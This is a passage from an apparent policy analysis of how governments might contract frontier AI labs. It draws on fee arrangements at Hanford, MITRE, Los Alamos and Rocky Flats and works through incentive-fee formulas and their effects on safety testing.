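The plant also held the reactors' cooling water in basins for several hours, then returned it to the Columbia River with some radioactivity in it. By late 1946, after General Electric had taken over, the waste tanks were filling up with sludge, and the operators used a bypass to empty tanks elsewhere as an emergency measure. The Manhattan District nevertheless credits the plant with an "excellent safety record," in a passage mainly about its own workers.

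Some of the pressure came from the government. In 1947, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons plants, complained that General Electric was building housing and waste tanks before production facilities. In the 1950s, the company sometimes tried to limit production for safety reasons, and the commission's Production Division reprimanded it.

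General Electric did not always argue for caution, though. By 1958, it was running the three wartime reactors at 1,350 megawatts, more than five times their design power. A federal safety committee then froze power levels at Hanford. The company replied that better procedures and years of experience offset the added risk. It also thought a full containment building or a backup cooling system, at several million dollars each, was too expensive for such an unlikely accident, even though the government was covering the plant's costs. The committee relented in December 1958, once satisfied that the commission was seriously considering systems to confine a leak.

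DuPont also resisted some safety requirements at Savannah River. When the commission proposed limits on radioactive releases, a DuPont engineer replied that normal releases would stay well within the limits, but that the company could not guarantee this in unusual circumstances. He suggested rewording the rules so that DuPont could meet them. His answer may have been candid, but it also reduced what the company had to promise.

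### What the missing fee explains

These cases can't isolate the effect of paying no fee, because each contract also differed from an ordinary one in other ways. The indemnity should have made DuPont less careful, since the government would pay for any damage. The company was careful about the Chicago site anyway, so something else must have outweighed the indemnity there.

Reputation is the most likely candidate. DuPont had already suffered from the "merchant of death" label, and an explosion near Chicago would have been impossible to hide. Iodine drifting from a secret plant was invisible, and any harm might not appear for years. Concern for its reputation would therefore have given DuPont a much stronger reason to prevent a highly visible accident than a slow leak, which roughly matches what it did.

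The war made people work hard, but it also made them hurry. DuPont's engineers had to design the full-scale plant before they could learn much from the pilot plant, because the government wanted plutonium as soon as possible. A $5 million fee would probably not have changed the schedule, since the government set it.

DuPont and General Electric also had different plans. DuPont wanted to return to its chemical business, so it had little to gain from extra nuclear work. It opposed a large effort on a second type of reactor and was reluctant to use Hanford to make polonium, another bomb material. General Electric wanted to become a reactor company, so it had more reason to please the commission and therefore to agree to higher power levels.

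DuPont may have found it easier to set conditions and to leave because it had no profit to lose. But a paid contractor with a profitable business elsewhere could have done the same. The evidence that DuPont took more care because it earned no profit is weak.

### How a frontier lab would differ

A frontier lab shares some of DuPont's circumstances. Insurers would find it hard to price the worst accidents its models might cause, so it could reasonably ask the government for an indemnity. It also has a reputation to protect and too few top engineers for all the work it could give them. If it agreed to a fee of one dollar, the government would still have to reimburse its salaries, which are far higher than civil service pay.

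The biggest difference is that a lab's commercial products depend on the same knowledge the government would be paying it to develop, whereas DuPont could hand over its patents and go back to making nylon. A lab that kept that knowledge could profit from the contract without a fee, much as General Electric did from Knolls, and would still have a reason to hurry. To put the lab in DuPont's position, the government would have to take the rights to the work and keep the work out of the lab's commercial models. Few labs would accept this for a dollar, particularly if their investors expected large returns.

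DuPont also wasn't racing other American companies to sell plutonium, but a lab that pauses a government project may lose ground to rivals that release better models in the meantime. A token fee does not offset that loss, and an indemnity covers only the damage the lab might cause.

The government wrote the production schedule at Hanford, so it could directly control one cause of haste. If an AI contract set a delivery date that left no time for a pause, a lab working for one dollar would face much the same pressure from its customer as one working for $100 million.

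## Using a nonprofit organization as the contractor

A government could also hire a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. The University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory on its own for about sixty years, and nonprofits still do a lot of technical work for US agencies. Nonprofits often ask for a fee anyway, and some of their reasons are good.

### Why an organization without shareholders wants a fee

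Many of these nonprofits operate a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, an agency sponsors an FFRDC to meet a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The sponsor does not have to seek competing bids, and it traditionally provides enough steady work to keep the core staff together. In return, the center must serve the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the sponsor. For-profit companies can also operate FFRDCs.

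One reason to pay a nonprofit contractor a fee is that the government pays late. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995), a report by Congress's audit office, examines MITRE, a nonprofit that does engineering work for the military and the aviation authority. In fiscal year 1994, the Army first funded MITRE's contract two months after work had started, and MITRE could not bill until then. By the end of January, MITRE had $85.6 million in unbilled costs, about 73 percent of its net worth, and $47.6 million in loans. Interest for the year came to $866,000, which MITRE needed a fee to cover because federal rules don't allow reimbursement of interest.

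Nonprofits also use fees to pay for research of their own choosing. A companion GAO report, also titled *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995), covers the Aerospace Corporation, which supports the military space program. In fiscal year 1993, Aerospace spent $11.5 million of its $15.5 million Air Force fee on research with longer-term goals than those of the Air Force's program offices. It credited this research with a 50 percent increase in the life expectancy of some satellite sensors. Aerospace wanted to keep paying for the research out of its fee because program managers with more immediate goals might not fund it. An AI lab could make the same argument for safety research that the contracting agency had not ordered.

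A fee can also cover the parent organization's costs and risks. At Fermilab, a government physics laboratory, the government generally does not reimburse the operator's head-office expenses or the pay of parent employees who sit on its board, under the August 2026 terms in the lab's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract*. Those terms also make the operator liable for certain losses, up to 1.25 times the largest performance fee it could earn that year.

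### How officials set the amount

The Defense Department's rule for nonprofit centers, *Fee requirements for FFRDCs*, requires contracting officers to consider whether any fee is appropriate. They look at the center's retained earnings, its plans to buy facilities, its need for working capital, and any "ordinary and necessary" costs that the government will not reimburse. The fee is therefore supposed to depend on what the nonprofit needs. Contracting officers may not use the department's usual scoring method, which bases a commercial contractor's fee on risk, contract type and invested capital.

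In fiscal year 1994, the Army and the Air Force paid MITRE a combined fee of $17.8 million, about 4.5 percent of estimated costs. The next year they paid $5.7 million. The fee fell only because the two services had begun to reimburse MITRE's independent research as overhead. That research had accounted for $12.4 million of the 1994 fee, and the rest of the fee rose slightly, from $5.4 million to $5.7 million. Comparing fees between centers therefore requires checking what each fee covers.

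The two services also disagreed about how much of a fee was needed. For 1995, the Air Force paid a fee of 0.9 percent of estimated costs and the Army paid 2.3 percent, mainly because they treated a planned bank loan differently. Small differences in the rate now involve much more money. MITRE spent $2.27 billion in federal funds in 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 398758* (2026), so a 1 percent fee on that amount would be about $23 million.

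### What auditors found

Defense auditors reviewed MITRE's spending of its 1993 fee and judged only 11 percent of it "ordinary and necessary." MITRE had spent $37,719 on a holiday party for executives and their guests, about $110 per person, and $5,547 on a security system for its president's home. It spent more on relocation allowances, which came to $689,265 in 1994, an average of $5,696 for each employee who moved.

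MITRE replied that commercial companies had similar expenses and that it needed to spend this way to attract good staff. It suspended the party but planned to keep the company cars. The Defense Department told GAO that none of this spending was improper under the contract or regulations of the time. Much of the problem was that nobody had written down what the fee was for.

MITRE had also underestimated its fees from other customers in three of the four years that GAO checked. Its 1994 estimate was about $1.2 million too low, which made its need for military money look larger than it was.

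At Aerospace, the disputed items included $562,000 in contributions, which the corporation said helped it hire and kept it on good terms with the community. Its spending on finding new customers also rose, from $54,600 in 1990 to about $1.4 million in 1994, as defense budgets shrank. Aerospace said it needed the business to keep skilled staff, and the Air Force partly agreed. A nonprofit can therefore want to grow, and a nonprofit AI lab might hurry to win its next contract even though it pays no dividends.

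GAO records that the Defense Department later required centers to itemize the unreimbursed costs they wanted a fee to cover. The department also banned fees for costs that the purchasing statutes expressly disallow. But when a fee is based on need, a center that spends freely this year may still be able to show a larger need next year. Aerospace thought that if it strayed from the agreed plan, the Air Force would try to cut its fee.

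### New operators at Los Alamos and Livermore

The nuclear weapons laboratories come closer to a test of whether a nonprofit operator is safer. The University of California had run both Los Alamos and Livermore since they opened. *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC* (Eklund and Oakley, 2007) recounts that Congress required the government in 2003 to put the contracts up for competition. New companies took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007. The university was a partner in both companies, with the engineering company Bechtel and other for-profit firms.

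By then, the University of California had begun to receive a fee. In 1994, GAO reported that the university's pay for running the Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley laboratories had risen from $13 million to about $30 million a year. Part of the fee already depended on performance when, in January 2005, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories for the Energy Department, announced a major fee cut over safety and security failures at Los Alamos under the nonprofit university's management (NNSA, 2005).

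The new companies could earn far more. The National Academies give these approximate annual amounts from the contracts in force around 2011, with Sandia, which Lockheed Martin ran, for comparison:

| Laboratory | Fixed fee | Maximum award fee | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $22 million | $52 million | $74 million |
| Livermore | $12.5 million | $29.5 million | $42 million |
| Sandia | $16 million | $9–10 million | $25–26 million |

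The maximum fees for Los Alamos and Livermore now totaled $116 million, compared with about $30 million for three laboratories in the early 1990s. Inflation accounts for only about $15 million of the difference. The new maximums were around 4 percent of the laboratories' budgets, though, which is close to the percentage MITRE received in 1994.

The change added overhead as well as the new fee. Livermore's director estimated the added overhead at $130 million, according to the National Research Council's *Contracts* (2013), while the council's committee estimated it at $70 million. The laboratory's budget in fiscal year 2010 was about $1.15 billion.

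The trade publication Exchange Monitor reports that the government hoped this money would buy a better safety and management culture. The results at Los Alamos were poor. In 2014, a badly packed waste drum from the laboratory burst and closed an underground repository for about three years, and the laboratory's operator lost most of that year's fee. The government replaced the operator in 2018, again hoping to improve safety and management.

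### The Augustine–Mies panel

The best-known criticism of the fees comes from a panel that Congress set up to study how the government runs its nuclear weapons work. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led the panel, which reported in 2014. Mies (2016), in *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman, Admiral Richard Mies*, told Congress that award fees had "diverted substantial energy and resources from mission execution." The laboratories and the officials overseeing them had once trusted each other, but their relationship had become arm's-length and sometimes adversarial.

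The panel wanted fixed fees that would fairly pay operators for their investment and their financial and reputational risk. It wanted longer contracts to become the main reward for good work. It also wanted fewer audits and inspections.

A government that wants its contractor to be careful should read this advice cautiously. The panel opposed award fees because it thought they wasted effort and damaged trust, and Mies offered no evidence that laboratories on fixed fees have fewer accidents. One of his complaints was that the Energy Department was too averse to risk.

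Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a watchdog group, accused the panel of conflicts of interest, citing Augustine's past at Lockheed Martin. But industry was divided. Nartker and Fletcher (2015) report in *Without Fee Incentives, DOE Risks Losing Competition, Industry Execs Say* that executives warned in early 2015 that the department would lose bidders if it stopped offering performance fees.

### Why the before-and-after comparison is weak

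Too much changed at once to blame the larger fee or the for-profit partners. The government opened the contracts to competition, raised the fees, put about 70 percent of the maximum fee at risk each year, and brought in new managers. The university remained a partner. Mies also said that the relationship had eroded over two decades, which means the erosion began about ten years before the new companies arrived.

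The effect of the new contract is also hard to judge because Los Alamos got a new operator after a period of poor performance. Such periods often end without any intervention, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the new contract worked. One serious accident eight years later doesn't show that the contract failed either, especially as the university had its own failures there.

Sandia is a possible comparison because a company ran it for a fee that had stayed at about $25 million a year since 1993. A fair test would need accident and security records from all three laboratories, adjusted for the hazards of their work, because Los Alamos handles far more plutonium than the other two. The evidence supports only the conclusion that bringing in for-profit partners with large award fees did not reliably fix a troubled safety culture.

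### Fee policy since 2014

The government partly followed the critics in 2014, when it moved Sandia toward a fixed fee. Lockheed Martin was to earn a fixed fee of $25 million a year by fiscal 2016, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol 18 No 20*. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz also wanted lower fees at the laboratories under what officials called a "public interest" model.

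Triad, whose senior partners are nonprofits, including the University of California, won the Los Alamos contract in 2018. Exchange Monitor reports that the university planned to put $10 million, about half of its expected 2019 fee income from the laboratories, into research grants. The contract, NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017), treats the laboratory as an FFRDC, but its conditional fee clause lets the government cut the fee after a safety or security failure.

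In 2022, after about 250 interviews, an internal NNSA panel made much the same criticism as Augustine and Mies. Leone (2022), in *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts*, says the panel urged the agency to drop award fees and run its sites as FFRDCs where possible. The panel found that the fees often put a site's leaders and its corporate board at odds with the mission, because they wanted to score well on the annual evaluation. It saw few benefits in award fees, one being that they attracted more bidders. When Leone wrote, NNSA's administrator had not decided whether to adopt the advice.

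Other parts of the Energy Department kept performance fees. Under Fermilab's 2026 terms, officials still grade the operator every year, and they can set the goals themselves if the two sides disagree. The University of California's contract at Berkeley keeps the maximum fee the same whatever the work actually costs, so extra spending on safety would not automatically reduce that maximum.

### Nonprofit structures at AI labs

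If a frontier lab were a nonprofit, the government could ask it to justify its fee by need and could reimburse its independent safety research directly. The government would also have to pay promptly, because a nonprofit can't sell shares to get through a bad year. A lab with MITRE's finances could be in trouble within months if officials held back money during a pause. Some university-run centers draw on a pool of advance payments, and a similar arrangement would help here.

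A company controlled by a nonprofit differs from a nonprofit because it can still have investors who expect a return. The law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg compare two such companies in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). A charitable foundation appoints OpenAI's whole board and may also receive some of the company's profits, which it can give to causes such as medical research. At Anthropic, a trust can appoint a majority of the board but does not exist to collect profits. Eldar and Ørberg argue that OpenAI can therefore justify a disputed government contract as income for charity, while Anthropic has less room to do so. Their argument is based on legal structure, and boards have wide discretion, so a contracting officer would be safer treating both companies as for-profit contractors.

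A commercial lab could also set up a nonprofit unit for the public work. Fermilab's contract requires a separate entity that only runs the laboratory, with guarantees from its parent organizations. Under that contract, a joint venture is nonprofit only if all its members are, so a venture that included the commercial lab would not qualify. A unit that did qualify could still pass profit to the commercial lab by renting computing from it at a price above cost, so the contract should limit such payments to cost.

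Keeping the unit's interests separate from those of the commercial lab that founded it would be harder. If the unit's researchers expected to return to the lab, and the lab could use what they had learned, the unit would have much the same reason to hurry as the lab. The rule that an FFRDC must be free of conflicts of interest would give the government grounds to object, but the government would need to settle who owns the models and where the staff may work next before it signed the contract.

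## Setting a formula that ties fee to cost, schedule and performance

A commercial lab will usually want a real fee, and the government can tie that fee to results. With an incentive fee, the lab knows in advance how much profit it will lose for each extra dollar or month it spends, including those it spends on safety.

### The cost formula

The two sides first agree on a target cost, which should be a realistic estimate. Between its minimum and maximum, the fee then follows the usual formula:

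fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

A contract to train and test a frontier model might have a target cost of $1,000 million, a target fee of $70 million, an 80/20 share ratio, and fee limits of $20 million and $120 million. An overrun of $250 million reduces the lab's fee by 20 percent of that amount, or $50 million, to its minimum. Savings of $250 million raise the fee to its maximum. The incentive therefore works only when the actual cost is between $750 million and $1,250 million.

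| Actual cost | Fee | Government pays | Fee lost if the lab adds $40 million of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million | $120 million | $820 million | None |
| $900 million | $90 million | $990 million | $8 million |
| $1,000 million | $70 million | $1,070 million | $8 million |
| $1,100 million | $50 million | $1,150 million | $8 million |
| $1,250 million | $20 million | $1,270 million | None |
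| $1,400 million | $20 million | $1,420 million | None |

Once the overrun passes $250 million, the lab can test as much as the government will reimburse without losing any more fee, but it also has no reason to avoid waste. Under *Subpart 16.4*, the formula should therefore stay effective over the full range of costs officials can reasonably foresee. A high maximum fee also comes with a low minimum, which can be zero or, in rare cases, negative.

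The foreseeable range of costs for a new kind of training run could be much wider than 25 percent either way. To cover actual costs from $500 million to $1,500 million with the same fee limits, the contractor's share would have to fall to 10 percent. This would also make extra testing cheaper for the lab, since the $40 million of testing would reduce its fee by $4 million instead of $8 million.

The formula also rewards a lab for skipping tests it had planned. If the target cost already included the $40 million, a lab that skipped the work would gain $8 million.

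### Adding schedule and technical performance

The government might also add $5 million to the fee for each month the lab delivers early and subtract $5 million for each month it delivers late. Kaiser-Hill's contract to clean up the Rocky Flats weapons plant combined cost and schedule incentives in this way.

If an extra safety test campaign costs $40 million and takes two months, the lab now loses $8 million for the cost and $10 million for the delay. This $18 million is about a quarter of its target fee. The government's bill rises by only $22 million, so the lab bears 45 percent of the campaign's cost rather than the 20 percent set by the share ratio.

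The contract also has to state whether the $20 million and $120 million limits apply to the whole fee or only to the part that depends on cost. If they apply to the whole fee, a lab whose calculated fee is far enough below the minimum has no financial reason to save money or time. If they apply only to the cost part, a lab that has overrun by more than $250 million loses no fee by spending more but still gains $5 million for each month it saves, so it has reason to spend almost any amount of the government's money to finish sooner.

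Incentives for technical performance reward results such as a missile's range or an aircraft's speed. *Subpart 16.4* suggests them for developing a major system when success is highly probable and the government knows its objectives at least in general terms. It also calls for specific test conditions and rules for interpreting the data. METR's three very different scores for one model show why these are necessary. The contractor should not gain or lose fee because of components the government supplies, which in an AI project might include the computing cluster.

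### Checking the implied exchange rates

Several incentives in one contract set exchange rates between cost, time and performance. In the example, a month is worth $5 million of fee, and spending another $25 million reduces the lab's fee by $5 million. The lab would therefore spend up to $25 million to finish a month sooner, and the government would pay for it. If finishing a month sooner is worth only $10 million to the government, the schedule incentive is much too strong.

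The implied price of a month is the schedule payment divided by the contractor's share, so it changes with the share ratio. At a 50/50 split, the lab would spend only $10 million to save a month.

Suppose the contract also pays $2 million for each percentage point on an agreed capability test and $1.5 million for each point on a ten-point safety score. The exchange rates would be:

| Improvement | Added fee | Equivalent in cost | Equivalent in time |
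|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery one month sooner | $5 million | $25 million | 30 days |
| One more percentage point on the capability test | $2 million | $10 million | 12 days |
| One more point on the safety score | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | 9 days |

An official can check these rates by working out which trade-offs would benefit the contractor. This lab would gain by delivering ten days sooner with a safety score one point lower. Few officials would knowingly agree to that, but they might well sign a contract that rewards it if the weight on safety looked respectable. The two-month test campaign would have to raise the safety score by 12 points to pay for itself, but the scale stops at ten.

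Under the regulation, multiple incentives should "compel trade-off decisions", which is sensible for a missile's range and weight. The regulation also warns against exaggerating one technical characteristic at the expense of the whole. But even well-balanced incentive weights don't solve the multitask problem, because the safety score covers only the safety work that someone can measure.

### Keeping safety work out of the trade

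The government can reduce the fee a lab loses on extra testing by reimbursing approved safety work outside the formula. It excludes the work from both the target cost and the actual cost, because excluding it from the target alone would make every dollar of testing count as an overrun. With the work excluded from both, the lab would lose $10 million of fee on the campaign instead of $18 million.

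This gives the lab a reason to describe ordinary engineering as safety work, since each dollar it moves out of the formula earns it 20 cents. An official should therefore approve safety work in advance, and the lab should record the costs of that work in a separate account.

The remaining $10 million comes from the delay, and the contract can remove it by extending the delivery date by one day for each day of approved testing. *Subpart 16.4* already calls for contracts with schedule incentives to state what happens after delays caused by the government or beyond the contractor's control. But a lab that decides to test for two more months has arguably caused its own delay, so the contract should name safety delays explicitly.

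The extension should also be automatic. If the lab had to negotiate for it and expected to succeed half the time, the campaign would still cost it $5 million on average. But a lab that had fallen behind for other reasons could declare a safety delay to gain time. The contract could limit this by requiring a trigger that an outsider can verify, such as a test result at a capability threshold.

With both changes, running the campaign neither reduces nor increases the lab's fee. The government can give the lab a reason to test by making safety a condition of any fee. A lab that skipped required tests or failed a security standard would then earn no fee, even if it finished early and at low cost. This fits the regulation fairly well, because the regulation's incentives apply to performance targets, not minimum requirements. The contract would have to state that the safety condition overrides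 the $20 million minimum fee.

A weighted sum is a poor way to score some kinds of safety because strong results in one area can make up for weak results in another. *A Note on Incentive Fee Contracting* (Thrall, 1965) examined whether incentive fees would work for subcontractors. It found them safe when each component adds to the overall result, but warned of magnified effects when the poorest component determines it. Protecting model weights is closer to the second case, since a thief needs only one way in. Thrall also found that components have very little room to vary when their results multiply like independent probabilities. If ten safeguards must all work and each independently works 95 percent of the time, the whole set works only about 60 percent of the time.

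The condition still depends on detection. Suppose the lab's target fee is $70 million, and running the required campaign would cut it to $52 million because the contract has neither of the other remedies. The lab would expect a higher fee from skipping the campaign if the chance of being caught were below about 26 percent. If those remedies protect the lab's cost and schedule, running the campaign doesn't reduce the fee, so even a small chance of being caught means that skipping it lowers the expected fee. But a lab with its whole fee at stake has a strong reason to hide a failure. The condition is therefore best suited to things an inspector can check, such as whether the lab ran the tests at all.

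### Inflated targets

The contractor helps set the target cost and usually knows more than the government about the likely cost. In a RAND paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Incentive Contracting*, Fisher (1968) shows that the contractor gains more from raising the target by a dollar than from saving a dollar, because the target fee is usually a percentage of the target cost.

In the example, the target fee is 7 percent. The lab earns 20 cents for each dollar it actually saves, but 27 cents for each dollar it adds to the target, because it receives 7 cents of extra target fee and 20 cents for an apparent saving. If the lab expects to spend $1,000 million but persuades officials to accept a target of $1,100 million, its fee rises from $70 million to $97 million. The government pays $27 million more and records a 9 percent underrun.

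A padded target does not usually make the lab more willing to test, because the lab still loses 20 cents of fee for each extra dollar it spends. The lab can also keep padding the target after signing. Fisher notes that a contractor may suggest many changes to the work, since each one is a chance to raise the target.

He recommends competition for the contract and better government cost estimates. Competition was often missing in his day because the company that developed a weapon could usually count on the production contract. Government estimates were weaker than competition because they relied on past contracts, many of which had no competition and gave contractors little reason to keep costs down. Frontier AI would present similar difficulties because there are few qualified bidders and the government has almost no cost records.

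### Evidence on cost control

The US Defense Department moved heavily toward incentive contracts after it revised its rules in 1962. Fisher reports that cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts fell from 37 percent of defense contract spending in 1960 to 10 percent in 1967. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara claimed that costs under incentive contracts would be 10 percent lower.

Several researchers tested that claim by measuring *cost growth*, the percentage by which actual cost exceeds the target or estimate. Arnold, McNicol and Fasana (2009), in *Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes?*, compare five studies. The earliest is Cross's *A Reappraisal of Cost Incentives in Defense Contracts* (1966), and the others are Fisher's *A Reappraisal of Incentive Contracting Experience* (1968), an Army study by Launer, GAO's *Incentive Contracts* (1987), and a study by Frazier,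 Cloos and Kimko. Many of the contracts in these studies are fixed-price incentive contracts, which use a similar formula but make the contractor pay everything above a ceiling price.

| Study | Contracts | Cost growth | Did a larger contractor's share go with lower cost growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, 1966 | 93 cost-plus-fixed-fee, 43 fixed-price incentive | 6.3 points lower with incentives | No |
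| Fisher, 1968 | 1,007 Air Force contracts | 5.1 points lower with fixed-price incentives, 0.6 points lower with cost-plus-incentive-fee | No |
| Launer, 1974 | 53 cost-plus-incentive-fee | No comparison with fixed-fee contracts | Only for underruns |
| GAO, 1987 | 62 fixed-price incentive | 0.2 percent on average | No |
| Frazier and colleagues, 2001 | 7 cost-plus-incentive-fee, 19 fixed-price incentive | −6 percent on average | Yes |

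Incentive contracts had lower cost growth than fixed-fee contracts, but this does not show that they saved money. If the fee had made contractors more efficient, larger shares should have produced larger savings, and most of the studies did not find this. Padded targets would also produce lower cost growth, as would using incentive contracts for work with predictable costs, which officials are supposed to do. The cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, the type in the example, had almost no advantage in Fisher's data.

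Contractors also want more profit for taking the risk. Arnold and colleagues sampled about 6,900 Air Force and Army contracts and found that the negotiated profit was 1.1 percentage points higher on cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts than on fixed-fee contracts. On a $1 billion contract, that would be about $11 million.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) examined 93 award-fee and incentive-fee contracts that were active between fiscal years 1999 and 2003. Contractors had overrun the target price, or expected to, on 52 percent of the 27 contracts that had only incentive fees. Contractors would miss a fair target about half the time anyway, because some jobs turn out harder than expected, so this rate doesn't by itself show that the fees failed. The size of some overruns is more worrying. The Navy expected the LPD 17, an amphibious ship, to exceed its $644 million target price by at least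 139 percent.

The clearest success GAO found was a Patriot missile production contract that saved $42 million. Officials credited a cost model they had developed on the previous contract. They could set a good target because they had bought nearly the same thing before, but a government hiring a lab to build a new kind of AI model would have no such purchase to base a target on.

Schedule incentives did not reliably work either. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the Army wanted to destroy its chemical weapons faster and offered one contractor fees for reaching four milestones. The contractor missed the third, and the program fell more than a year behind. The Army then postponed the milestone by 14 months and offered the contractor another chance to earn 80 percent of the fee. The Defense Department blamed technical problems that no contract language could have prevented.

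One likely reason for these weak results is that contractors care about more than the fee on a single contract. Logistics Management Institute's *An Examination of the Foundations of Incentive Contracting* (1968) compares six studies, including one by Frederic Scherer and one that Booz, Allen and Hamilton did for NASA during the Apollo program. Most of the six agreed, and none disputed, that companies put growth, reputation and future business ahead of profit on the current job. Companies also limited their own profits, because very high profits could provoke an investigation. Managers found it hard to pass the incentive on to engineers, who often did not know which contract they were working on.

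The studies did find some benefit in negotiating a formula, because it made officials plan more carefully and tell the contractor more clearly what they wanted. Contractors tended to ignore the formula if it conflicted with the government's interest. The Logistics Management Institute warns that many of the contracts studied came from the early years of the policy, when contractors' shares were very low. Some of the studies also advised against using incentives in research and early development, where costs are so uncertain that the fee becomes a gamble.

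None of this research measured safety. If a 20 percent share does little to make a contractor economize, it may also do little to discourage a lab from testing. But labs already have commercial reasons to hurry, and a schedule bonus adds to them. Companies in the 1960s protected a product's performance because customers would notice it, but customers are less likely to notice a security weakness or a skipped test.

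Later evidence did not settle whether the formulas control cost. According to HSToday, fixed-price incentive contracts accounted for almost half of the $65 billion that the Defense Department committed to major weapons programs in fiscal year 2019. GAO found that the department had not assessed whether these contracts controlled cost and schedule.

### Share ratios that change

More recent work tries to remove the reward for padding. Miller and Clift (2025), in *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, adapt a formula by Wang and San Miguel. The contractor chooses its own target cost, and its choice determines the other terms:

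target fee = N ÷ target cost

contractor's share = N ÷ (target cost)²

N is a constant that the government sets by multiplying its own cost estimate by the fee it wants to offer. The lower the target cost a contractor declares, the larger its fee and its share of any savings or overrun. Putting this fee and share into the usual formula gives a total fee of 2N/T − N × C/T², where T is the target cost and C is the actual cost. The total fee is highest when T equals C, so the contractor does best by declaring the cost it expects.

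For the $1,000 million job with a $70 million fee, N is 70,000 when all amounts are in millions of dollars. With an honest target, the lab's share is 7 percent, so the $40 million of testing reduces its fee by $2.8 million instead of $8 million. Overstating the target by $100 million now loses the lab about $0.6 million, whereas it earned $27 million under the ordinary formula. A lab might accept that small penalty to get a larger approved budget.

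Miller and Clift also let officials revise N after seeing the contractor's estimate. This could undo the scheme, because a contractor that expects a higher estimate to raise N once again has a reason to inflate it. Miller and Clift tested the formula on simulated data but not on a real contract.

They would also change the terms as a program matures. In a simpler formula they consider, the government sets a low penalty for wrong estimates in early development, raises it as the design settles, and eventually moves to a fixed price. This suits an aircraft that becomes more predictable and better understood. A lab's later models may have more predictable costs but also more dangerous abilities. If the contractor's share in the original example rose from 20 to 50 percent during the contract, the same $40 million of testing would reduce the lab's fee by $20 million instead of $8 million, unless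 the government paid for the testing outside the formula.

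## Paying for early completion at Rocky Flats

The best-documented case of a contractor paid to finish dangerous work quickly is the closure of Rocky Flats, which made plutonium parts for nuclear bombs 16 miles from downtown Denver. Production stopped in 1989, after the FBI searched the plant for evidence of environmental crimes, and workers left plutonium in pipes and equipment. In the mid-1990s, the Department of Energy expected the cleanup to take about 70 years and cost more than $36 billion. Kaiser-Hill, a joint venture of two engineering companies, finished it in ten years and earned a very large fee. Injuries became much rarer over that decade, but the site also had a fire, several spills of radioactive material and a series of safety violations.

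### The 1995 contract

Kaiser-Hill took over in July 1995. The previous operator, EG&G, had collected an award fee of about $1.7 million despite marginal safety performance, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992). The department now wanted to pay for defined results, so each year it agreed on performance measures with Kaiser-Hill and attached a sum of money to each measure. Kaiser-Hill could also earn 35 percent of the savings from cost-cutting proposals that the department approved, and half of that share went to its employees.

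Both kinds of payment had problems. In *Audit of the Contractor Incentive Programs at the Rocky Flats Environmental Technology*, the department's inspector general, Layton (1997), found that officials had approved three proposals that were not innovative and mostly returned no money to the government. Kaiser-Hill received almost $5.6 million for the three, based on claimed savings of about $16 million. One proposal counted savings from staff cuts that the department and EG&G had already planned. Officials also paid about $6.9 million under performance measures that were vague, undemanding or concerned with procedure instead of results.

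The yearly measures may also have influenced behavior too strongly. Dan and Sandlin (2001), in *The Rocky Flats Closure Contract*, write that the measures led to behavior "at odds with the long-term project needs." Dan managed the contract for the department and Sandlin managed it for Kaiser-Hill, so neither was a neutral observer. Both sides wanted the next contract to pay for closing the site.

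### The 2000 closure contract

In 1997, the department set a goal of closing Rocky Flats by the end of 2006 for about $7 billion. It negotiated the closure contract with Kaiser-Hill alone, though it kept the option of inviting competitors. The cost-plus-incentive-fee contract took effect in February 2000, with a target cost of $3,963 million and a 70/30 share ratio.

| Actual cost | Fee under the cost formula |
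|---|---|
| $3,563 million or less | $460 million (maximum) |
| $3,763 million | $400 million |
| $3,963 million to $4,163 million | $340 million (target) |
| $4,463 million | $250 million |
| $4,796 million or more | $150 million (minimum) |

A separate schedule incentive paid Kaiser-Hill an extra $20 million if it finished by the end of March 2006, and $15 million if it finished on December 15, 2006. The bonus fell to zero by the end of March 2007 and then became a penalty, which reached $20 million a year later.

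The schedule incentive could be small because the cost formula already rewarded speed. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup* (2001) estimates that a two-year delay would have added as much as $630 million to the project's cost, or about $860,000 a day, mostly for salaries and upkeep. At that rate, each day saved was worth about $260,000 to Kaiser-Hill outside the $200 million band in which the fee stayed level. The schedule incentive added $19,000 to $142,000 a day, depending on the date.

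Kaiser-Hill had to wait for most of this money. It received provisional payments of about $6 million a quarter, half the quarterly average of the target fee. The contract defined completion by seven conditions, such as demolishing the buildings and meeting state standards for water leaving the site. Kaiser-Hill would collect much of the withheld fee after meeting the first four, which covered the hardest and most hazardous work.

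Kaiser-Hill also accepted the risk of finding contamination in unexpected places, as long as total waste stayed within agreed estimates. In return, the department had to supply shipping containers and disposal sites on time, and both sides planned on $657 million a year in funding.

The contract replaced the department's standard fee-reduction clause with preset cuts for safety and security failures. For the worst events, such as a death that Kaiser-Hill caused, the department could take six months of fee, or roughly $25 million at the target rate. It could take up to $2 million for conditions significantly adverse to safety and up to $250,000 for lesser signs of inattention. A shutdown that delayed the whole project by three months would have reduced the fee by about $23 million through added costs alone, more than most of these cuts.

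### Cost, fee and completion date

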